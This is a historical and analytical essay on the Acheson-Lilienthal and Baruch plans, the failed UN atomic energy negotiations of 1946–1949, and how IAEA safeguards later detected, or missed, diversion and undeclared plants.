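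Ten diffusion plants with 300 inspectors each would need 3,000 people, far fewer than the armies that states were keeping for their security. The estimate shows that close inspection of such plants would be expensive and unpopular, but not that it would be impossible. The fear that suitable inspectors would be hard to recruit was probably overstated, since the IAEA later found professionals to do much of this work.

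### When the plant itself is the violation

The consultants' most original argument, the "red light", was about how to interpret what inspectors found. Under an international monopoly, a national mine or plutonium reactor is a violation in itself, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a violation a plain danger signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one state in 20 is cheating, and 90 per cent of cheating states show some warning sign, such as unexplained purchases of pumps and pipes suitable for an enrichment plant. Where national plants are legal, 20 per cent of honest states also show the sign, because they buy the same equipment. Under an international monopoly, honest states have far less reason to buy it, and only 1 per cent show the sign. For 2,000 imaginary states, the results are as follows.

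| Invented example | National plants with inspection | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating states that show the sign | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest states that show the sign | 380 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| Chance that a state showing the sign is cheating | 90 in 470, about 19% | 90 in 109, about 83% |
| Cheating states that show no sign | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, about four out of five warnings are false alarms. Other governments would hesitate to impose sanctions on that basis, let alone go to war, and after several false alarms they might stop paying attention. In the second case, most warnings are real. Inspectors see the same sign in both cases, and it is stronger evidence under the monopoly only because fewer honest states show it.

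The whole gain comes from the fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The real fall could be smaller, because each innocent explanation that remains under the monopoly makes the signal less clear. Chemical factories also buy pumps, for example, and the owner of a gold mine could recover uranium as a by-product, as the previous section described, without making a bomb.

The result also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose the monopoly calmed national rivalries, as the consultants hoped, and only one state in 100 cheated. Of the 2,000 states, 20 would be cheats. Eighteen of them would show the sign, but so would about 20 honest states, so slightly less than half of the states showing it would be cheating. The world would be safer, but governments would have less reason to believe that any particular state showing the sign was cheating.

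A more serious objection is that states can have clear signals without a monopoly. The consultants compared their plan with a world in which governments had only promised not to make bombs. If governments must also declare every enrichment plant, as IAEA rules now require, an undeclared plant is a violation whether or not inspectors can prove it was for weapons. A ban on enriching uranium above a fixed level would also give a clear signal, since a single sample could show that a state had broken it.

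A monopoly would still have an advantage, though a smaller one than the consultants' comparison suggests. It would leave no lawful national enrichment plant for a government to misuse, and no lawful national industry to provide cover for a secret plant. A state that may not enrich uranium at all has fewer excuses than one with a declared plant, which can say that its new pumps are spares and that its centrifuge engineers are doing their ordinary jobs.

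The argument has a limit, because making a plant illegal does not make it any easier to find. In the bottom row of the table, ten cheating states show no sign under either system. If cheats learned to hide better, so that only 30 per cent of them showed the sign, a sign under the monopoly would still mean cheating about 61 per cent of the time, but 70 of the 100 cheats would escape notice under either system.

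Barnard and colleagues relied here on their belief that a whole secret programme would be too vast to hide. They admitted that camouflage or a remote site could conceal a particular plant. Elsewhere in the study they allowed that a state might hide even a vast effort, though they thought other measures could reduce the danger. They had some reason for caution, since they had just visited Oak Ridge, which the United States had built and run in secret during the war.

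### The doubts of Conant and Groves

The consultants showed Acheson's committee a first draft in early March 1946. Two committee members, James Conant and General Groves, thought the draft played down the need for inspection too much and described inspection too negatively. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal readily agreed to make changes, but Wu found that the published version was still negative in its general tone.

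Conant and Groves had identified the main gap in the plan, which was that the Authority would still have to search for plants it did not know about. An international owner with a narrow right of access could be worse at finding them than a body that only inspected but had wide access.

Some of the consultants' own technical advisers took the same side. In May 1946 an informal group associated with Benedict's committee said the most important safeguard was giving inspectors complete access to any place in any country. The group thought no safeguard would be reliable without it. Ozga found the same view in the later UN plan, which combined international ownership with a right to search factories, military bases and ships. The plan brought back much of the friction the consultants had hoped to avoid and added the difficulties of ownership.

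There was a political reason for saying less about inspection. When John Hancock, Baruch's adviser, said he would prefer more inspection and less ownership, Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and Wu records that they never settled the matter. Acheson may well have been right about the Russians, but their refusal would not have been evidence that inspection could not work. The same objection applied to his own side's plan, since a government that would not admit inspectors was unlikely to accept foreign geologists and plant managers.

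### Which premises depend on the technology of 1946

The estimate of 300 inspectors and the monthly losses of 1 or 2 per cent apply to particular plants and instruments. Neither is much use for judging a centrifuge plant with modern measuring equipment, and anyone applying the argument to another technology would need new figures. The overlap between peaceful and military enrichment is more lasting, because the same process produces both reactor fuel and bomb material. Whether the overlap is as close in other fields has to be judged separately for each one.

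The argument from rivalry is not specific to nuclear technology, but it is strongest when a small secret lead could be decisive, as it could in the world the consultants were planning for, where no nation would have its own bombs. The problem of keeping up with technical change is also general, and it is probably worse in fields that change faster than nuclear engineering. It is a stronger reason to give the control agency good researchers than to have it manage every plant.

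The clear-signal argument would apply to any technology, but it is weaker when many people have an innocent reason to own it. In 1946 hardly anyone had such a reason, because uranium had few commercial uses and there were no nuclear power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear technology was then used in only a few places, whereas firms around the world already use artificial intelligence. A monopoly over a technology in general use would turn many ordinary businesses into offenders. Governments would have to grant exemptions, which cheats could then use as excuses.

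The consultants made a good case that inspection would fail if national industries faced no other limits, but they did not show that it would fail if states also had to declare their plants, cap their stocks and keep enrichment below a fixed level.

The argument rested on a belief among planners in the 1940s that an ineffective system would be worse than none, because honest states would give up their weapons and be at the mercy of those that cheated. Ozga found that the governments which later set up the IAEA knew about the weaknesses of national inspection, and that many of the weaknesses predicted in the 1940s did appear. Those governments went ahead because they thought an imperfect system was better than nothing, but they were also asking less of it. The 1946 plan was meant to let every state live safely without atomic bombs, while the IAEA began work when several states already had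 them and intended to keep them.

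## Why the United Nations negotiations failed, 1946–1949

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch agreed with the consultants that inspection was not enough, but he thought their plan was also too weak. Wu suggested that his standing in Washington was a large part of his appeal, since many members of Congress feared that negotiators would give away the secret of the bomb. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing after Baruch assured the committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and sign nothing without Congress's consent. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to work under him, partly because they wanted to stay free to oppose him.

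The UN Atomic Energy Commission was made up of the members of the Security Council and Canada. Its founding resolution included two clauses that the foreign ministers had agreed to as a bargain in Moscow in December 1945. The Americans wanted the Commission's work to proceed in stages. The Soviets accepted this in return for a clause that made the Commission answer on security questions to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By the end of 1946 the delegates were arguing about at what stage the United States would give up its bombs and whether the veto could protect a state that broke the agreement. They also disagreed about whether an international body should own atomic industry at all.

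### Ownership or inspection

On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. He kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal design, but after mining companies and his own advisers objected, he gave up international ownership of the mines. He asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a word that left the terms open. In July the United States clarified in a memorandum that states and companies could keep their mines under the Authority's supervision, but that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium the mines produced.

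This gave up part of the "red light", because a national uranium mine would no longer be a violation in itself. The Authority would have to check whether all of the mine's ore was reaching the international stockpile, which is the kind of accounting the consultants had hoped to avoid.

Gromyko answered five days later with a draft convention, whose terms he repeated in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Each state would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy its stock within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months it would pass laws to punish anyone who broke these rules. Gromyko proposed a committee to study how outsiders would know that a state had complied. Wu quotes Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy, who thought these proposals "constituted no plan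 at all". In July Gromyko also objected to inspection, saying it was irreconcilable with the sovereignty of states.

The Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through Stalin's cables. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet disarmament proposals for omitting international control. He asked to add a call for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

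The details followed on 11 June 1947 in a five-page paper, which the United Nations catalogues as *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947). Governments would keep their mines and plants. An international commission would inspect them periodically, check the stocks, ask for reports, and study the production process as far as necessary. It would also carry out special investigations where it had reason to suspect a violation. The Soviet delegates refused to accept inspectors living permanently at the plants.

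Ten of the Commission's twelve members developed the American proposals into what became the majority plan. In their first report, of December 1946, they decided that the international agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground. In the second, of September 1947, they tried to calm fears that the agency would be too powerful by describing its ownership as "in the sense of a trust". A trustee holds the title to property but must use it for other people, on terms set by someone else. Here the treaty would set the terms, and the signatory states would jointly be the beneficiaries. For example, the agency would own stored uranium, but the treaty would lay down how to distribute the stores among countries. The members thought that such decisions affected world security too much to leave to the agency.

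| | American proposals, 1946 | Majority plan, 1946–47 | Soviet proposals, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | National or private, under the Authority's "dominion" | National ownership allowed, under the agency's control | National, with periodic inspection |
| Uranium after mining | The Authority owns it | The agency owns it in trust | National, with inspectors checking stocks |
| Enrichment plants and large reactors | The Authority owns or manages them | The agency owns them in trust and runs them | National, with periodic inspection |
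| Suspected secret plants | Free access for the Authority's staff | Wide powers of search, with warrants in some cases | Special investigations where there are grounds for suspicion |

In April 1948 a majority of the Commission's working committee rejected the Soviet paper as an inadequate basis for control. American officials called it mainly a matter of "bookkeeping and reports", and the majority complained that it virtually ignored secret plants. Gromyko replied, fairly enough, that the paper provided for special investigations, and asked whether anybody pictured inspectors "gallivanting" about a foreign country without a reason.

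His rule would have worked very unevenly, though, because inspectors need some information before they can have grounds for suspicion. In the United States they could have found it in newspapers, congressional hearings and company reports. But between 1946 and 1954 the Soviet Union was practically closed to foreigners other than diplomats and communists, according to a history by Adam Ulam that Wu quotes. A secret plant beyond the Urals might never have aroused suspicion. The majority had good grounds for wanting wider access, but the Commission could have discussed that separately from international ownership.

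### The Soviet case against "managerial control"

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He predicted that the agency would interfere arbitrarily in matters that belonged to states alone. Baruch answered in an October 1946 speech that every treaty takes away some sovereignty and that states accept this freely because they gain by it. T. F. Tsiang, the Chinese delegate, added in 1948 that the limits on sovereignty would fall equally on every government. He thought them a "timid step" compared with the world government that some scientists were demanding.

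These answers are correct but incomplete. Most treaties set specific obligations that a government knows before it signs. The majority plan would have installed a foreign body inside the country as owner and employer, with the power to decide questions that nobody had foreseen. The trust clauses limited this power but did not remove it, because the agency would still have had to interpret them every day.

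The economic objection follows from the first. In June 1948 Gromyko told the Security Council that his government would not let the Soviet economy, or any branch of it, come under foreign control. He singled out the agency's right to allow or forbid new atomic plants. The majority plan required plants and stockpiles to be distributed so that no aggressor would gain an advantage by seizing those on its territory. If Soviet planners had wanted ten atomic power stations in a region with no coal, the stations and their fuel might have upset this distribution. The agency would then have had to refuse, however badly the region needed electricity and however well the Soviet government had behaved. American planners would have faced the same rule, but they had less reason to fear the people applying it.

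In 1946 the division of atomic production among states was a worry about the future, but the Soviet government was still arguing about it in November 1948. A draft directive to its delegation that month, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, described national production quotas as not useful unless states prohibited atomic weapons.

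Gromyko's strongest objection was probably to the voting. He expected the United States to dictate the agency's decisions, and pointed to what had happened in the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. The votes supported him at least on the size of the majority. The Commission approved its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and its second by ten to one, with Poland abstaining. In the autumn of 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. On a governing board with the same balance, the Soviet Union would have had about one vote in eight and would have lost every dispute that divided East from West.

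Some of the forty countries supported the plan for their own reasons, not on American orders. Wu observed that many countries could not afford to build a bomb after the war and hoped the plan would give them a share in the benefits of atomic energy. Their reasons would have mattered little to the Soviet government, which expected to lose the vote anyway. Even an agency with no American bias could have outvoted the Soviet Union, so Gromyko weakened his case by describing the proposed agency as a tool of American industrialists and financiers and suggesting that it needed only a retired American general at its head.

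His remaining objection was that the United States would keep its bombs in the meantime, so the delegates turned to the order in which the steps should happen.

### Who would give up what, and when

Acheson's committee had insisted on stages from the beginning. Vannevar Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its army home and relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. Acheson also thought the early stages would show whether other governments meant to keep the agreement. The consultants accepted the need for an orderly transition, but they disliked writing distrust of the Soviet Union into a plan that depended on cooperation. They added a section on stages mainly because someone else would have written it otherwise.

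That section specified only the first step, in which the Authority would survey and take control of raw materials. It did not say when the United States would hand over its enrichment plants or stop making bombs, and Acheson's covering letter stated that the plan did not require the United States to stop making them at the outset. Baruch gave no dates either. In July 1946 Truman wrote to him that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. That month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific.

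The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed before a system of control began. It later made some concessions. In 1947 its delegates proposed that inspection of all plants making nuclear fuel should begin as soon as a control convention took effect. They then accepted two amendments, under which the agency would be set up before inspection started and inspection of the mines would begin at the same time as that of the plants. According to Gromyko, the Americans replied that it was too early to discuss the question. He told the Security Council that the United States wanted to control other countries' raw materials while keeping its own plants free of control, and asked whether uranium ore was more dangerous than an atomic bomb.

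The Commission adopted a procedure for moving from one stage to the next, without fixed dates. The treaty would contain a complete schedule of stages, and the Commission itself would decide when each was over and the next could begin. The third report, of May 1948, repeated the first report's description of this procedure word for word. The procedure did not address the Soviet fear of a hostile majority, because the countries that had supported the American plan would have decided when the Americans had to disarm.

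Each order would have protected the side that proposed it. If the talks had adopted the American order and the arrangement had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, its plants and the people who knew how to use them. It would also have learned where Soviet uranium was, and probably a good deal about Soviet industry. The Soviet Union would have lost secrecy and, if it had paused its own programme, time. Under the Soviet order, a collapse just after the United States destroyed its bombs would have left it with no atomic weapons and no knowledge of what the Soviet Union was building, while Soviet troops remained in central Europe.

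The American loss in the second case would have been smaller than it sounds, because a government could break up the casings and detonators, keep the plutonium, and assemble new bombs within weeks. The delegates understood this. In 1947 they debated whether states should "destroy" their bombs or "dispose" of them, and the American representative said that the real issue was who would control the nuclear fuel afterwards. The Soviet representative would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons, and the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" meant.

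A series of smaller exchanges might have reduced the risk to both countries. The United States could have stopped making bombs when Soviet territory opened to surveyors, and put part of its fuel under international guard when inspectors reached the first Soviet plant. The Commission never drew up such a schedule, and the Americans may have had a reason not to want one. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department and later wrote a history of the talks. Bechhoefer believed that by January 1947 American demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". The bargain did not cover Soviet divisions in Europe, so an honest timetable might have shown the Americans keeping their bombs for many years.

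### Punishment and the veto

The demand for automatic punishment came from Baruch. The consultants had expected a serious violation to lead to war, but did not think it was their job to design the procedure for starting one. When Baruch proposed fixed penalties, their group and Acheson's unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. Two of the three military chiefs he consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, also had doubts. Baruch went ahead and won Truman's approval. He told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to make bombs, because other states would have to respond to a violation too quickly for a long discussion.

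A later American memorandum listed the offences, which included having a bomb, separating bomb material without permission, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. The Security Council would decide on the punishment by a vote that no single power could block. The memorandum also suggested extending the UN Charter's right of self-defence against "armed attack" to cover preparations for an atomic attack.

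The Soviet Union refused to limit the veto. Gromyko said in July 1946 that it would be wrong, "perhaps fatal", to weaken the rule that the great powers must agree on questions of peace and security. His draft convention made any violation a grave international crime, and he proposed a committee to work out sanctions. But the Security Council would have to impose them under its existing rules, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

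Gromyko was defending a rule that the Americans had wanted too. When the Charter was drafted in 1945, the US administration kept the veto on security questions because it would not let other countries order American troops into action and knew that Congress would not either. In 1948 the Senate recommended giving up the veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members, but its Foreign Relations Committee warned that all the great powers would resist giving it up over the use of force. Baruch's exception to the veto was only for atomic energy, but it would have applied to the kind of decision on which his own government most wanted to keep the veto.

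Baruch tabled his proposals on 5 December, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The Commission's majority sided with Baruch and included the proposals in its first report. Under them, a state that wilfully broke the treaty would have no legal right, by veto or otherwise, to escape the consequences.

It is hard to see what abolishing the veto would have achieved in practice. If the Soviet Union had been caught building bombs in 1948 and the Council had voted ten to one to punish it, punishment would still have meant war with the Soviet Union. Governments willing to fight could have done so without the vote, perhaps under the right of self-defence that the American memorandum itself invoked, and the vote would not have persuaded the others to fight. Abolishing the veto might have mattered more against a small country protected by a great power.

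Bechhoefer thought that the dispute over the Security Council veto let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason", since it could defend the Charter and say less about ownership and inspection. In 1947 the Soviet delegation offered an amendment under which the control agency would take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". This could have moved the discussion from the Security Council to the agency's powers, which Bechhoefer considered a much less sensitive subject. The Americans did not find out which cases the Soviet delegates had in mind.

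### Was the plan to blame?

In a study for Congress, Wu blamed much of the failure on how the Americans designed the plan. They first worked out what an effective system would need, then expected other governments to accept it because of the technical facts. The scientists would not comment on politics, and the diplomats treated the scientists' conclusions as fixed. Hardly anyone in Washington asked what the Soviet government could agree to. Wu thought the two sides might have done better to start from the minimum each needed and look for a system that met both minimums.

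The plan had avoidable faults, the clearest being that it provoked a fight over the veto. The second report is a partial test of whether a milder design would have helped. By September 1947 the majority had turned ownership into a trust and drafted 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had abstained on the first report, voted against the second. This is some evidence that better drafting would not have rescued the talks, but it isn't decisive, because the majority had not changed its position on foreign management or on the date for giving up the bombs, the points the Soviet Union cared about most.

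### Good faith and the two bomb programmes

Other explanations assume that one government, or both, never wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway concluded in a Wilson Center essay that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. According to a Department of Energy history, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the Baruch proposals.

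Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributed the Soviet refusal to Stalin being close to having his own bomb. This slightly overstates Soviet progress in 1946, since the first test was almost three years away, but the programme was advancing. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, six days before the Commission voted on its first report. Wu, writing in 1972 with less information, dated the start-up to late 1947.

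A bomb programme is poor evidence of bad faith, however. A government that hoped for an agreement but doubted it would get one would also have kept building, as the United States did throughout the talks. Gromyko also said that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that was Stalin's reason, he might in theory have behaved differently towards an America that was ready to disarm, but the Americans never tested this by naming a date for giving up their weapons.

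There is evidence against the American side too. Zaidi and Dafoe judged that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who used both American and Soviet sources, stressed the news of Soviet atomic spying, which broke early that year. According to Times Higher Education's review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they argued that trusting the Soviet Union and giving up the atomic monopoly would then have been "political suicide" for Truman. On this account the Baruch Plan was bound to fail, because a version that Stalin might have considered would have ruined Truman politically.

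In Craig and Radchenko's account, as summarised in a Rising Powers Initiative review, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, while Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country and would stop at nothing to get his own. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War until September 1945, had wanted to approach the Soviet Union directly and early, but the reviewer found no comparable official in Moscow. Such officials may still have existed, since anyone who disagreed with Stalin had good reason not to write it down, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that there was still little historical work on the Soviet side.

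### Secrecy

Secrecy affected what each side believed about the other. In 1945 Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while General Groves thought twenty years more likely. Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told Baruch's team that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. The shorter estimate gave the United States a reason to bargain quickly, whereas Groves's implied that it could wait for its own terms. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, as Bush and Conant had expected, but Wu found that American negotiators apparently behaved as though they had plenty of time.

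American secrecy also hindered the technical work. In October 1946 the Commission's scientific committee concluded that nothing in the available facts made effective control technologically impossible. Its Soviet member agreed only on the understanding that this finding was "hypothetical and conditional", because the committee had to rely mainly on what the United States had chosen to publish. Gromyko later argued that a committee without real production data could not have shown that any particular plan would work. His objection was reasonable, and it applied equally to his own plan.

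The Soviet Union had a bomb programme to hide, but Ulam thought its government feared above all that foreigners would discover how weak the country was after the war. Inspectors looking for uranium plants would have seen ruined towns, poor roads and half-built factories, and a hostile general staff could have used their reports to choose targets. Promises about the inspectors' good conduct could not remove this danger, because the information would have been useful whatever their intentions. International ownership would have carried the same danger as inspection, though an owner would have had people in the country all year round.

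### A rivalry that would have sunk any plan

Craig and Radchenko argue more broadly, according to the publisher's summary on Perlego, that the bomb made half-measures useless, and that cooperation had to be total when no two nations had ever been less prepared for it. Wu similarly concluded from the American records that a workable agreement would have needed concessions beyond anything states normally made. Zaidi and Dafoe called the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Even if the negotiators had removed the veto clause and settled the quarrel over stages, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

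The dates fit fairly well with the claim that the failure was overdetermined. While the Commission sat, the United States and the Soviet Union clashed over Greece, Czechoslovakia and Berlin, and the Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in the summer of 1948, as the Berlin blockade was beginning. But the claim can make the early months look more settled than they were. In late 1945 the Soviet Union had accepted the creation of the Commission, and talking to Moscow had not yet hurt Truman politically. Wu reports that Joseph Lieberman, a future US senator who had written a book on the negotiations, argued that American recognition of a Soviet sphere in eastern Europe might have made Moscow somewhat more flexible on inspectors. She adds that nobody could prove or disprove this.

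Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, together with Stalin's decision to have a bomb, best explains why the negotiations failed. Because of this rivalry, neither government would let the other keep a military advantage during the transition, and each expected the other to cheat. The faults in the American plan influenced which clauses the delegates argued over, but probably did not decide the result.

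### What the failure shows about international management

Zaidi and Dafoe treated the episode as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They advised learning more from how the decision-makers behaved at each point than from the fact that they failed. It is also hard to draw a lesson about international management from the failure, because the Soviet inspection plan of 1947 failed in the same talks. If the defeat of the majority plan proved that states will not accept international ownership, the defeat of the Soviet plan would prove that they will not accept national ownership with inspection, which many of them later accepted.

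The Soviet Union rejected foreign management as too demanding, and the majority rejected the Soviet form of inspection because it offered too little assurance. A stronger inspection plan, with resident inspectors and a right to search anywhere, might have satisfied the majority's technical advisers, some of whom had thought access more important than anything else. Neither side proposed it. The American plan tied wide access to international ownership, while the Soviet plan kept ownership national and allowed only narrow access. The stronger plan would very likely have failed too, because Soviet territory was so closed.

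The forty states that voted for the plan, with six against, gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it. Few of them had any atomic industry to hand over, and all of them knew that the plan could not take effect without the Soviet Union. The vote therefore does not show that most states were ready for international management.

Two of the three disputes would have troubled any agreement between these governments. Whether the agency inspected or owned nuclear facilities, they would have had to settle when existing bombs would be eliminated and what would happen to a great power that cheated. The third dispute, over ownership, was about who would control the agency. If a hostile majority controls an inspectorate, it can publish an unfair report, but the accused government can dispute the report while its reactors keep running. A hostile majority on the board of an agency that owns the facilities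 can refuse to build a power station or shut it down. International management therefore requires more trust in the agency's governance than inspection does, and the Soviet Union in 1946 could expect to lose nearly every vote.

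## Verification: how inspectors check national nuclear programmes and what they have missed

### Inspection becomes the normal system

Before 1970 inspectors usually saw only part of a country's nuclear industry. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. They gave it powers to hold and supply nuclear material, which it has rarely used. Its inspectors checked particular reactors or shipments of fuel, usually because the seller had made inspection a condition of the sale. The buyer could build a second reactor from its own parts without having to declare it to anyone. Some sales did not require inspection. Canada, for example, supplied India with a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

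The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, extended inspection to whole countries. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All five had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They keep the right to develop nuclear power, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

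The treaty left enrichment and reprocessing under national control, so it resembles the Soviet paper of June 1947 more than any other plan of the 1940s. American officials had called that paper mainly bookkeeping, but twenty years later the United States and the Soviet Union together promoted a similar system for other countries, without having to submit to it themselves. West Germany and Japan wanted narrow inspections to protect their commercial secrets. Under the standard agreement of 1971, inspectors on routine visits go to agreed points inside declared plants.

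The IAEA calls its checks under these agreements safeguards. Their stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. A government that wants a bomb despite its agreement can take material from a plant inspectors visit, build one they do not know about, or stop letting them in.

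### Diversion from a declared plant

Inspectors guard against diversion mainly by material accountancy. The operator measures everything that enters and leaves part of a plant, and stops from time to time to count what is there. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the amount that should remain. The difference between that figure and the count is the "material unaccounted for". If a store begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, it should hold 250 kg. If the count finds 247 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements, choosing items at random so that the operator cannot prepare only the ones they will check.

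Because no measurement is exact, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material is almost never zero, and a plant can show a gain even when nothing has been diverted. The error matters when it is large compared with a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The problem is worst at large reprocessing plants. Spent fuel contains about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year, the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as the expected measurement accuracy at such plants, and a 1 per cent error on that amount is 80 kg, or ten times the significant quantity.

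Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and inspectors set the alarm threshold so that these errors alone would cause a false alarm in one balance out of twenty. The inspectors could draw up a balance once a year or, with more work, every month.

| Plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year | One balance a year | Monthly balances |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each balance | 80 kg | 6.7 kg |
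| Loss that triggers an alarm | 132 kg | 11 kg |
| Chance that a single theft of 8 kg triggers an alarm | 6% | 33% |
| Single theft that inspectors would catch 95% of the time | 263 kg | 22 kg |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 5% | 46% |

With one balance a year, the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium hardly changes the chance of an alarm. Monthly balances would catch one such theft in three, but they would also produce a false alarm in nearly half of all years. A thief who took 700 g a month would have 8.4 kg after a year, but would raise the chance of an alarm in any one month only from 5 to about 6 per cent. Inspectors can add up the monthly losses and look for a trend, which works if the measurement errors are random and tend to cancel out. But an instrument at the plant's entrance that reads slightly high all year produces the same trend as theft.

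In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over a quarter of a century, a shortfall of about 3 per cent. The operators later traced most of it to waste, radioactive decay and mistaken estimates of what the fuel had contained. Nobody found any sign of diversion, but the shortfall equalled about 25 significant quantities and took years to explain.

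At plants of this kind the IAEA therefore relies heavily on monitoring the routes by which plutonium could leave. Inspectors check the building against its drawings during construction, while the pipes are still visible. They seal stores and install cameras and radiation detectors along the exit routes. These measures make theft much harder, but they do not measure how much plutonium is inside. The planners of 1946 were right that accounting alone could not protect a large plutonium industry, and better instruments have not yet changed this.

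Assessments from the 1940s were too pessimistic about enrichment. The IAEA's glossary lists an expected accounting error of 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant, compared with 1 or 2 per cent a month in the 1940s. If 8,000 kg of uranium-235 passed through a modern plant in a year, the error would be about 16 kg. That is well below the significant quantity for low enriched uranium, which is set at 75 kg of uranium-235 because the material needs much more work before it is usable in a bomb. A bigger worry is that the operator might secretly reconnect the centrifuges to enrich further. Inspectors can detect this by wiping the equipment with a cloth and analysing the dust. In January 2023, samples from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, although Iran said the plant was enriching to 60 per cent. Iran described the particles as the result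 of an unintended fluctuation.

Inspectors also have to detect diversion in time. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA (2026) states a goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The agency estimates that turning the metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days, so a prepared state that diverted metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts before the next one.

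In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's government ordered a crash programme to make one bomb by the following spring. It planned to take the highly enriched fuel from its research reactors between inspectors' visits, which came every six months. War stopped the work in January 1991, when the engineers had hardly begun. Inspectors later accounted for the fuel but learned of the plan only in 1995.

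### Plants that nobody declared

The crash programme was a late addition to a much larger effort. Inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. In other buildings there, Iraqi engineers were developing calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that had enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The engineers were installing these machines in a full-sized plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

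The plant was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. In June, with help from intelligence agencies, a team caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying calutron parts. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team managed to photograph the convoy.

Barnard and colleagues had worried that inspectors would fail to recognise a new process, but in Iraq inspectors missed an old one that most experts thought no sensible government would still use. The consultants had also suggested that an unexplained demand for electricity might reveal a secret plant, but the Iraqis ran the power to Tarmiya underground from a substation several kilometres away. Iraq had a duty to declare the plant and broke its agreement by hiding it, so in one respect the old warning signal existed,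 but it was useless until somebody saw the plant.

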